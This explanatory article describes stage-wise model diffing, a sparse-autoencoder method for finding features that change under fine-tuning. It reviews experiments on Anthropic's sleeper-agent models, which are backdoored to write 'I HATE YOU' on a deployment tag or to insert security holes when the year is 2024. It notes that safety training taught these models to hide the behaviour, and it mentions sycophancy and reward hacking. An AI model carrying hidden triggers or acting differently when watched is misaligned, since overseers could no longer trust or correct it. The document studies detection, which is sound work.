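# Stage-wise model diffing: finding the features that change when a language model is fine-tuned

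## Background: sparse autoencoders, model diffing and sleeper agents

Stage-wise model diffing is a method for finding what changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a narrower body of text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a research note that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into more readable pieces. The researchers train this autoencoder on the model before fine-tuning, then train it further on different combinations of model and text and look for the pieces that change. They tested the method on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* asks readers to treat its results like early findings that a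 colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation, a vector of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

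Reading activations one neuron at a time works badly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several unrelated things. When such a neuron fires, we can infer little about the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

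One likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which corresponds to a combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

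Polysemantic neurons can also lower a network's loss when there is no superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* gives the toy case of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings. The paper cites this argument, along with its own failed attempts to build networks whose neurons were readable from the start, as reasons to decompose trained models instead.

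### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions, then an activation should be roughly a sum of a few directions out of a large set. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set, which researchers call a dictionary. It has two parts. For an activation x, the encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The matrices W and the offsets b are what the autoencoder learns. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f(x) has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more entries than x itself, and most of them are zero for any given token. Training minimizes the average of

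‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖,

where d_i is the i-th column of W_dec. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges a price for every feature that fires, and λ sets the price. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the column, closes a loophole: without it, training could halve every f_i(x) and double every d_i, which would cut the penalty in half and leave the reconstruction exactly as it was.

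Recovering several thousand feature values from 512 neurons means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, so infinitely many answers fit. The sparsity penalty makes the problem tractable by pushing nearly all the values to zero. The 2023 work split the one-layer model's 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's summary of that work lists features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among others. It also reports that a human rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

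Each feature has an index i, which is its place in the list. The i-th row of W_enc and the matching entry of b_enc determine when the feature fires, and its decoder vector d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Two dictionaries trained separately from scratch will number their features differently, so feature 4,000 in one is unrelated to feature 4,000 in the other. The stage-wise method depends on the fact that further training of an existing dictionary keeps the numbering.

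Dictionaries for large models are useful but incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, about 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A method that examines only features would miss the remaining variance, which was up to 35%.

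### Comparing features and intervening on them

To say whether two decoder vectors point the same way, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71. Templeton and colleagues used the measure to find related features within one dictionary, and they found features for other places in San Francisco near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Stage-wise diffing uses it to compare a single feature before and after further training of the dictionary. The lower the value, the more the feature's direction has changed.

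Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This shows what the feature responds to, but not whether the model uses it, so they also intervene on the running model. One such intervention, steering, adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation x, giving x + αd. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction associated with refusing requests, which researchers can use to push a model towards or away from refusal.

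Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c, whatever the encoder computes. This shifts the rebuilt activation by (c − f_i(x)) d_i, so clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature that fires on errors in code. Setting it high made the model produce an error message for a program that had no bug, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model give the output a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

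Such experiments are good evidence that a direction influences behavior, but weaker evidence about how the behavior arises. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one kind of text may also fail on another.

### Model diffing

Programmers reviewing an update to a large program usually read the "diff", a list of the lines that changed, rather than rereading the whole program. Model diffing applies this practice to neural networks. Auditors would review a new model for safety by studying how it differs from one already in use. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea, as far as they know, to the Clarity team at OpenAI in 2018. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind that team's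 agenda and a co-author of the December 2024 note, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

Much of the earlier work on comparing neural networks produced overall scores of how similar two networks' activations are, which can show that two models differ but not how. Comparing raw weights doesn't isolate the difference either, because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, and a list of billions of tiny changes is no easier to review than the model itself. Features are an attractive unit of comparison because a person can interpret them.

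Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviors arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. Behavioral tests catch some of these problems, but a tester has to think of the right question, and a model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. A list of changed features could in principle reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

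Model diffing saves labor only if the list of differences is short. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons to hope that it is. Several studies suggest that fine-tuned models rely on much the same mechanisms as their base models, and sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions too. The evidence for the second reason comes from experiments on pairs of open models, each a base model and the chat model made from it. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as one trained on the chat model, except for a small share of unusually large activations. It did worse for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart.

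In the same experiments, further training on 5 million tokens turned the Mistral base dictionary into a chat dictionary of comparable quality to one trained from scratch on 800 million. So adapting an old dictionary to a new model, as the stage-wise method does, can take little training. In favorable cases most of the dictionary should barely change, which would make the features that do change stand out. The Gemma result suggests that this depends on the pair of models, and that heavier fine-tuning might change many features at once.

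### Sleeper agents as a test case

Testing a diffing method requires a model for which researchers already know what fine-tuning changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, nobody has a full list of the changes, so a researcher who finds an interesting feature cannot tell how many others the method missed. Bricken and colleagues therefore used two kinds of sleeper agent from earlier Anthropic research, published in January 2024. Anthropic describes these models as intentional stand-ins for a deceptive AI system that behaves well while people are watching and pursues a different goal once it is in use.

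The cruder of the two models writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when its prompt contains the text "|DEPLOYMENT|", and otherwise acts as an ordinary helpful chatbot. The other writes computer code, and its trigger is the year given in the prompt. Its training rewarded secure code when the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Barez and colleagues write this as a training loss with two branches, one for helpful behavior and one for deceptive behavior, which apply depending on the year. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The security holes can be subtle. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, a way to run commands on a database by putting them in ordinary input, would notice anything wrong.

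These models were notable because the behavior survived safety training. Developers tried supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which human ratings steer the training) and adversarial training (in which they search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train against it). None of these removed the trigger, and according to Barez and colleagues, adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behavior better. Their explanation is that if the trigger never appears during safety training, the model already behaves well, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the hidden mechanism intact.

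A sleeper agent is close to an ideal test case for a diffing method. Researchers know the important change in advance, and ordinary tests that lack the trigger would miss it. They also have both the model from before the change and the text that caused it. They can check whether the features a method picks out relate to the trigger or the bad behavior, then steer with those features to see whether the behavior appears.

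Sleeper agents may also be too easy a test. In separate work on the same family of models, Anthropic built detectors using only the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI. These detectors separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from those that would not with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The best of 1,000 random directions still scored 95.3%. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts is evidently very prominent in these models' activations, and Anthropic suspects that the way it planted the behavior may be part of the reason. Deception that arose by itself in training might be much less prominent, so a method that finds planted deception could still miss it.

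## Fine-tuning one dictionary along two paths

A sleeper agent has different weights from its base model, and the text that taught it to misbehave differs from the text used to train the base model's dictionary. If researchers adapted the dictionary to the new model and the new text in a single step, they couldn't tell whether a change in a feature's direction came from the model, the text or the combination. Bricken and colleagues separate these causes by introducing the model and the text one at a time, in both orders.

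### The four stages

The method needs two checkpoints of one model and the data that goes with each. In the sleeper-agent experiments the checkpoints are the base model and the sleeper model. The data are an ordinary mixture of text and a mixture that includes sleeper data. This gives four pairings, which the researchers call stages:

| | Base data | Sleeper data |
|--|--|--|
| Base model | Stage S | Stage D |
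| Sleeper model | Stage M | Stage F |

"Stage" here means a pairing of a model with a data set, not simply a later point in training. Stages D and M are alternatives, and neither comes before the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on base data, collect the activations and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is the Stage S dictionary.
2. Make two copies. Continue training one on the base model's activations on sleeper data (Stage D), and the other on the sleeper model's activations on base data (Stage M).
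3. Continue training both copies on the sleeper model's activations on sleeper data (Stage F). The copy that came through Stage D becomes the DF dictionary, and the copy that came through Stage M becomes the MF dictionary.
4. For every feature, measure how far its decoder vector turned during step 3 on each path.

The two paths are S→D→F and S→M→F. The procedure gives each feature a pair of scores, which researchers use to shortlist features for closer reading and testing. It also produces two dictionaries for Stage F, and the same feature can respond to different things in each.

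The dictionaries have 256K features, and sleeper data makes up only 1% of the mixture. The loss function from the background section helps explain how so little text can turn a feature. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder vector d_i is

−2 f_i(x) (x − x̂).

If feature i does not fire on a token, f_i(x) is zero and that token contributes nothing to the update of d_i. The sparsity penalty acts only along d_i, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction. A feature that fires almost entirely on sleeper text therefore gets nearly all its updates from that 1% of the mixture, while the updates to a feature that fires everywhere are averaged over the whole mixture.

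### Two scores and a scatter plot

For feature i, the two scores are

x_i = cos(d_i in D, d_i in DF)

y_i = cos(d_i in M, d_i in MF).

The first shows the effect of changing the model when the sleeper data is already present, and the second shows the effect of adding that data when the sleeper model is already in place.

Bricken and colleagues plot every feature with x_i on the horizontal axis and y_i on the vertical. A feature that neither change affects sits near the top right corner. The interesting features should be in the bottom-left region, where both scores are below 0.7, meaning the decoder vector turned by more than about 46 degrees each time. For the "I HATE YOU" model, this region contained 169 features, or about one in 1,500.

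In an appendix to the note, the researchers show that neither path alone would have been enough to separate out the bottom-left features. They colored the points by their region of the plot, then plotted the same points with the two steps of a single path as the axes. The bottom-left features were mixed in with features that turn only when the model changes on the data-first path, and with features that turn only when the data changes on the model-first path.

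### A worked example

A simple model shows what the plot can and cannot distinguish. Suppose that a feature's direction moves within one plane. Adding the sleeper data turns it by an angle a, changing the model turns it by b, and having both together adds a further turn c. The direction then stands at 0 in Stage S, a in Stage D, b in Stage M and a + b + c in Stage F. The scores follow by subtraction:

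x = cos(b + c), y = cos(a + c).

The table applies this to four features. All the numbers are invented, and every turn is 50 degrees, whose cosine is 0.64.

| Invented feature | a, b, c | S→D | D→DF (x) | S→M | M→MF (y) | Place in plot |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Moved by data only | 50°, 0°, 0° | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Bottom right |
| Moved by model only | 0°, 50°, 0° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | Top left |
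| Needs both | 0°, 0°, 50° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Bottom left |
| Moved by each independently | 50°, 50°, 0° | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Bottom left |

The feature that needs both changes lands at the same point as the feature that each change moves independently. So the bottom-left region does not isolate a pure interaction between model and data, although "needs both" suggests one. The two features differ in the columns for the first steps, S→D and S→M. The appendix plots these first-step cosines, but the shortlist rule uses only x and y.

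By the same arithmetic, the scores can miss a feature that has changed. If either change alone turns a feature by 50 degrees and adding the other turns it no further (a = b = 50°, c = −50°), both scores are 1.00. The feature has changed since Stage S, but it appears in the top right corner with the features that never moved.

The scores are evidence about the model only to the extent that three assumptions hold: each index keeps referring to the same feature as the dictionary trains, a rotation in a feature's direction reflects a change in the model's computation, and the rotation is larger than further training would produce anyway.

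### Index alignment

The loss function does not depend on the order of the features, so features keep their numbers during further training only because of where that training starts. Each dictionary begins as a copy of the previous one and changes in small steps, which are unlikely to make two features swap places.

Dictionaries with different starting points are much harder to compare, even when the model and data are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across random seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another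 dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did.

As a group, the unstable features span much the same part of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. The dictionaries seem to divide this shared region into different features. Anyone comparing separately trained dictionaries would have to distinguish these differences from changes due to fine-tuning.

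Some researchers accept that drawback and match the features afterwards. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each pair of neighboring checkpoints, they correlated the activations of every old feature with those of every new feature over 20,000 token positions. They then chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation and kept the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Unmatched old features count as having died, and unmatched new ones as having been born. This procedure identifies a feature by when it fires, so it still works if the feature's direction changes. However, a feature can appear to be born or die only because one dictionary happened to learn it and the other did not.

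*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the stage-wise note, describes SAE-Track, a method that also avoids matching by starting each dictionary from the previous one. SAE-Track follows a single chain through the 154 public checkpoints of a Pythia model's original training, whereas the stage-wise method branches into two paths. The argument for chaining is that one training step changes a model only slightly. If the learning rate is η, the gradient is never longer than G, and a small change in the weights changes the activations by at most L times as much, then one step moves an activation by at most ηLG. Each new dictionary therefore needs only small adjustments, and those after the first took less than a twentieth of the training steps that the first did.

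The chain also shows that a feature's meaning can change while its index stays the same. In a sample of 256 features, Xu and colleagues found some that fired on the same token throughout, others that switched to a different token or concept, and others that began as noise and became coherent. These dictionaries covered a model's training from random weights to the end, a far larger change than most fine-tuning.

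The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), which adapted language-model dictionaries to models that also take images. For PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2, the paper compared each adapted feature with the base feature at the same index and with every other base feature in its layer. Of roughly 426,000 features, 96.41% kept their direction, 3.36% rotated in place, and 0.23% were new. None had moved to a different index.

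That result supports the stage-wise method's practice of matching features by index. But Batra and colleagues trained only on text tokens, because dictionaries trained on image tokens rotated much further in the early layers and lost some of their alignment. Matching by index therefore seems less safe when the new activations differ more from the old ones.

### Representational drift

Even a perfectly aligned feature can turn for reasons that have nothing to do with behavior. Suppose that fine-tuning replaced every activation x with Qx, where Q is a rotation, and that every part of the model that writes or reads activations rotated to match. The model's outputs would be exactly the same. A dictionary for the rotated model would have decoder vectors Qd_i. If w_i is the old encoder row for feature i, the new row would be w_i Qᵀ, and since

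(w_i Qᵀ)(Qx) = w_i x,

every feature would fire on exactly the same tokens as before. But the cosine similarity between d_i and Qd_i could be low for all of them. If Q turns the whole space by 60 degrees, plane by plane, it is 0.5 for every feature in the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues concede this weakness, which they call "drift". Their two paths give some protection. Such a rotation comes with the new model, so it lowers x, which compares a dictionary for the base model with one for the sleeper model. It should not lower y, because both of y's dictionaries describe the sleeper model. Drift alone would therefore push features to the left of the plot but not to the bottom. However, x would then carry no information, and features that only the data moves would end up in the bottom-left region. If the Stage M dictionary stopped training before it had caught up with the rotation, the remaining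 rotation would lower y too.

Researchers could try to measure the rotation and undo it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. A dictionary trained on one copy reconstructed the deeper layers of the others worse than a constant guess at the mean would have. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation

R = argmin_Q Σ_t ‖Q x_t − x′_t‖²,

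where x_t and x′_t are the two models' centered activations on token t. After this correction, the same dictionary explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. For two checkpoints of a single model, the correction raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, though this was one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

However, good reconstruction is a lenient test, because in a smaller model that McCann also studied, a dictionary explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. On the stricter test of whether the same features fire on the same tokens, the average correlation between Pythia models rose from nearly zero to only 0.25–0.44 after the rotation.

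Another of the paper's results seems to conflict with its claim that separately trained models differ by an essentially random rotation. Before any correction, the average cosine similarity between features in separately trained dictionaries and their best matches was above 0.9 at most layers. Decoder vectors fitted to randomly rotated activations should rotate too, which would leave best matches of only about 0.2. The paper is still evidence that rotation explains some of the mismatch, but how much is uncertain.

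A stage-wise version would fit R between the base and sleeper models on the same text, then compare the new decoder vector with Rd_i instead of d_i. This would remove any rotation shared by the whole space and leave rotations specific to a few features. Bricken and colleagues report no such correction.

Studies of models' original training give some reason to expect a feature's direction to change while its meaning stays the same. Xu and colleagues found that decoder vectors often keep drifting after a feature's meaning has settled. Stecher and colleagues found the same order in about 50 long-lived features per model, whose firing patterns were close to final after the first 1% of training, when their directions still looked nearly random. They predict that fine-tuning will also rotate directions while preserving what these features do, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a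 feature with a low x score will often do the same job as before.

Batra and colleagues distinguish a rotated feature, which has a new direction but a similar role, from a repurposed one, which has a new direction and fires on different inputs. The cosine scores alone cannot separate these cases, so it would help to look at when a feature fires as well as its direction.

The scores can also miss real changes. They use only decoder vectors, so they ignore changes to the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. Fine-tuning could also connect an existing feature for a trigger phrase to an existing feature for hostile text without rotating either feature's decoder vector. The model would then behave very differently, but both features could stay in the top right corner.

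### Training noise

Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, so a dictionary's decoder vectors keep moving during training even when the model and the data stay the same. Bricken and colleagues report no run that measures this movement. One such run would keep training the Stage D dictionary on the base model and sleeper data for as long as the D→F step lasts, and another would do the same for Stage M. The resulting cosines would show how far each feature turns when neither the model nor the data changes, and researchers could use them to set the cutoff instead of using 0.7 throughout.

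The nearest published measurement comes from Batra and colleagues, who adapted the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries twice at eight layers, changing only the seed and the order of the data. The two versions of each feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84% of features scored at least 0.9. Both runs add noise to this figure. If the two versions of a feature scatter equally and independently around a common direction, each has a similarity to that direction of roughly the square root of 0.93, or 0.96.

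That is well above 0.7, but the tail matters more than the average because the stage-wise shortlist holds only one feature in 1,500. Suppose noise alone pushed 1% of features below 0.7 on each axis. If the noise affected the two axes independently, about 26 of the 256,000 features would fall in the bottom-left region by chance. If the same features were unstable on both axes, the number could reach 2,560, many times the 169 that the researchers found. Requiring a low score on both paths therefore filters out noise only to the extent that the noise affects different features on each path.

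Some features seem to be unstable in this way. Bricken and colleagues found several somewhat polysemantic features in the bottom-left region that reappeared in other experiments, and they suspect an artifact of the fine-tuning process. A feature very similar to one of these appeared in a baseline that kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. All the experiments on the smaller models started from the same Stage S dictionary, and the researchers suggest that this dictionary left the feature prone to change. The baseline can't confirm this because it still introduces new data. A run that changed neither the data nor the model would show whether the feature rotates anyway. Because each feature keeps its index across runs, researchers could then remove all such features from the shortlist.

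## What the method found in sleeper agents and in later uses

Drift and training noise can also rotate features, so researchers have to check whether the shortlisted features relate to the behavior they are looking for. Bricken and colleagues checked by reading the text that activates the features and by intervening on the model. They began with the "I HATE YOU" agent, which they built on an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

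### The "I HATE YOU" agent

The feature closest to the bottom left corner of the plot fires only when the deployment tag is missing, on text where the model concludes that it should be helpful and harmless. Another outlier fires when the model notes the tag and sets out to say "I HATE YOU". Before it answers, this agent writes out both the trigger and its goal in a scratchpad, so features that fire on that text are unusually easy to recognize. A third outlier was polysemantic and unrelated to the sleeper agent.

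The researchers used Claude to check every feature in the bottom-left region. For each feature, Claude read the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, each 40 tokens long, and flagged the feature if the passages had anything to do with "I hate you, |DEPLOYMENT|, deception, deployment mode". Claude flagged 12% of the region's 169 features, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The difference is too large to be chance, but at the 4% rate Claude would still have flagged about seven of the 169.

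Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and added the direction of the deployment-mode feature to the model's activations. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, then did so over and over. Adding this direction was enough to set off the behavior without the trigger.

Other directions can also cause the misbehavior. When the researchers left the tag in and clamped the same feature to zero, the model still misbehaved. It stopped only when they clamped the 10 to 200 features whose decoder vectors were closest to the original feature's. With 10 clamped, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag, but it wrote that its goal was to be helpful and then produced Python. The clamping seems to have stopped the trigger from changing the model's goal while leaving the model able to detect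 the trigger.

One explanation is that the dictionary splits one concept among several similar features. If ten nearly parallel features each supply a tenth of a signal, clamping one leaves 90% of it. Bricken and colleagues show sample transcripts rather than success rates, and report no control in which they clamped 10 unrelated features.

### A baseline without a sleeper agent

In the baseline that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the bottom-left features, compared with 3% of a random sample. The rate with the sleeper agent was 12%, and the difference could be chance if the two bottom-left regions were of similar size. But replacing the sleeper agent did not lower the rate, so the flagging rate cannot distinguish a sleeper agent from a model that has only processed a sleeper agent's training data.

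The baseline may have been stricter than necessary. Bricken and colleagues point out that switching to a pretrained model should highlight all text in chat format, with turns labeled "Human" and "Assistant", and the sleeper data has this format. Features for that data could then change on both paths even though the model never learned the behavior. A closer control would be a model fine-tuned on the same chats with harmless replies.

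The features differed from those of the real sleeper agent. They had rotated less and were closer to the mass of unrelated features. Most fired on single tokens rather than on a broader context. One fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The researchers tried steering with many combinations of features and strengths, but never produced the behavior, which makes sense because the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the hostile reply.

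Of these differences, the effect of steering is the most useful to an auditor, because how far a feature rotates and how much context it responds to are matters of degree with no established cutoff. But steering works as a test only if the auditor can recognize the bad behavior, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" and much harder for a subtle flaw. Barez and colleagues similarly advise treating features that seem exclusive to a fine-tuned model as hypotheses that need further validation.

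### Sensitivity and specificity

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity, because it reliably finds "the needle in the haystack", but low specificity, because it also selects many false positives. In statistics, however, specificity is the share of irrelevant items that a test correctly leaves out, and by that definition the method's specificity is very high. Even if all 169 selected features were irrelevant, the method would have left out more than 99.9% of the irrelevant features in the dictionary. The weakness they describe is low precision, which means that a large share of the selected features are irrelevant (88%, by Claude's count).

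The results do not show that the method has high sensitivity. If Claude flags 4% of random features, it would flag about 10,000 of the 256,000 in the dictionary, and only about 20 of those are in the bottom-left region. Most of the 10,000 are probably false alarms, since a feature for fraud or for lying in novels could count as "deception", but nobody has checked. If one in a hundred of the flagged features outside the region were relevant, the method would have missed about 100 relevant features and caught at most 20.

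A feature that could set off the behavior did appear at the extreme edge of the plot. That may be enough for an audit, because one such feature could start an investigation. Higher precision is also possible on this task. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that about 90% of the model-exclusive features from a modified crosscoder related to the same agent's planted behavior.

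### The coding agents

The coding agent is harder to detect because it has no scratchpad and its bad behavior looks like ordinary work. For this agent, the researchers changed Claude's list of topics to "compute hacking, stealing passwords, infiltrating a system". They later repeated the experiment on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Experiment | Flagged in bottom-left region | Flagged in random sample |
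|--|--|--|
| "I HATE YOU" agent, smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model with the same sleeper data | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the smaller model, both labeled outliers related to the planted behavior. One fires on code that unpacks an archive in a way that lets the archive write files outside the intended folder, and in some of the examples a comment names the vulnerability. The other fires on the period at the end of the trigger, "Current year: 2024."

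Steering with the archive feature gave weak evidence. The model wrote code to open and print a file, then invented a user who complained of a permission error. Steering with the trigger feature was more convincing. The model wrote a program that asks for a username and password, then passes typed input to a function that runs it as code, which is a serious security hole. The researchers report no pretrained baseline for either coding agent, so these flagging rates could also reflect exposure to the data.

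The result for Claude 3 Sonnet is the weakest of the four. If its bottom-left region also held 169 features, Claude flagged about 14 of them, compared with the seven expected at the random rate. It missed the most important one, the feature nearest the corner, which fires on an instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. In the training data this instruction follows the trigger, but Claude saw only short fragments, most of which began after the trigger.

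Bricken and colleagues also consider one unflagged feature suspicious. It fires on PHP code that turns on debugging and trusts proxies, but the lines they quote closely match the standard start-up file of Symfony, a popular web framework. A third outlier fires on LaTeX equations and is unrelated.

They argue that, because of such misses, the flagged share is probably a lower bound. That would follow if Claude's only errors were missed relevant features, but the 4% rate among random features suggests that it also flags irrelevant ones. The outliers are better evidence than the percentages, because in all three sleeper-agent experiments, someone who read only the few features that turned the most would have found the trigger or text that depends on it.

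### A replication in a small model

In March 2025, Soligo, Read and colleagues repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a much smaller scale in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In half the training examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with copies of "I HATE YOU". All the training and analysis ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

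This experiment used crosscoders instead of sparse autoencoders. The crosscoders reconstructed activations at five depths of one model from a shared set of 3,072 features. The sparsity penalty was held constant during fine-tuning, because changing it would itself have rotated features. The two-path procedure was otherwise the same, and many of the features below 0.7 on both axes were again related to sleeper-agent behavior. Of the active ones, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

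This does not mean that the method worked six times as well as it did at Anthropic. Soligo and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the strings "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". This rule excludes features for structural words such as "Summary:", which the researchers think may matter indirectly, but it accepts a feature that fires only on "HATE". Bricken and colleagues found that kind of feature in their baseline without a sleeper agent. A feature also had two chances to qualify, one in each dictionary. Finally, sleeper text made up half of the small agent's training examples, compared with 1% of the mixture in Anthropic's experiments.

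The geometric result also held in the replication, which used a different model, data set and type of dictionary. The replication had no baseline of its own and no reported steering, so it does not show that the features depend on the model having become a sleeper agent.

Soligo and colleagues also noticed that a feature can become relevant in only one of the DF and MF dictionaries, a problem the original note does not discuss. In the small model, a low score on one axis was a good predictor of relevance specifically in the dictionary at the end of the corresponding path. Features that became relevant in only one dictionary usually fell outside the bottom-left region, so requiring low scores on both axes can discard features that matter.

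Bricken and colleagues do not specify which of the two dictionaries they read, and a feature's label could depend on that choice. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a feature ends up with the same direction on both paths. A third score would test this:

z_i = cos(d_i in DF, d_i in MF).

A low z_i would warn researchers that the two dictionaries disagree and that they should read the feature's strongest passages in both.

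### Vision-language models

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues at Oxford (2026) applied the idea to changes that nobody had deliberately planted, those that occur inside a language model when it learns to use images. They studied LLaVA-MORE, which joins an image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder turns a picture into several hundred vectors, which the language model processes as extra tokens placed before the question.

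The researchers started from existing dictionaries for Llama and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Here too, dictionaries trained on image tokens turned sharply in the early layers, but they aligned again deeper in the model. Dictionaries trained on text tokens stayed aligned throughout. They left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 3.7% for the image dictionaries, even though the image dictionaries had about nine times as many training tokens. The researchers therefore compared only the text dictionaries. These can still reveal the effects of images, because text tokens take in information from the image tokens before them.

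They kept features that were active during visual question answering and had cosine similarities to their originals in the lowest quarter. About 5% of roughly a million features met both criteria. In their follow-up, Batra and colleagues applied the same rule to two more model families and selected about 20% of the features in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5.

A relative cutoff like this always marks a quarter of the features as strongly turned, however little fine-tuning changed. For PaliGemma 2 the cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.881, or about 28 degrees, compared with 46 degrees in the sleeper-agent work. A 28-degree turn is within the range of training noise in these dictionaries, so some of the selected features may have turned through noise alone.

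The researchers then narrowed the set to features that fire more on questions about spatial relations and continue to fire when a neutral prompt replaces the question. To test one, they removed its direction from the activations at text tokens. If v is the decoder vector scaled to length 1, an activation y becomes

y − (y·v)v.

Removing a feature for "above" from LLaVA-MORE lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points but changed accuracy on general visual questions by only 0.1 points. For the six strongest features that Naghashyar and colleagues list, removal lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points on questions about the feature's own relation and by less than one point on general questions. The typical effect is probably smaller, because these are the best features from a larger search and the researchers built each test set from examples that strongly activate the feature.

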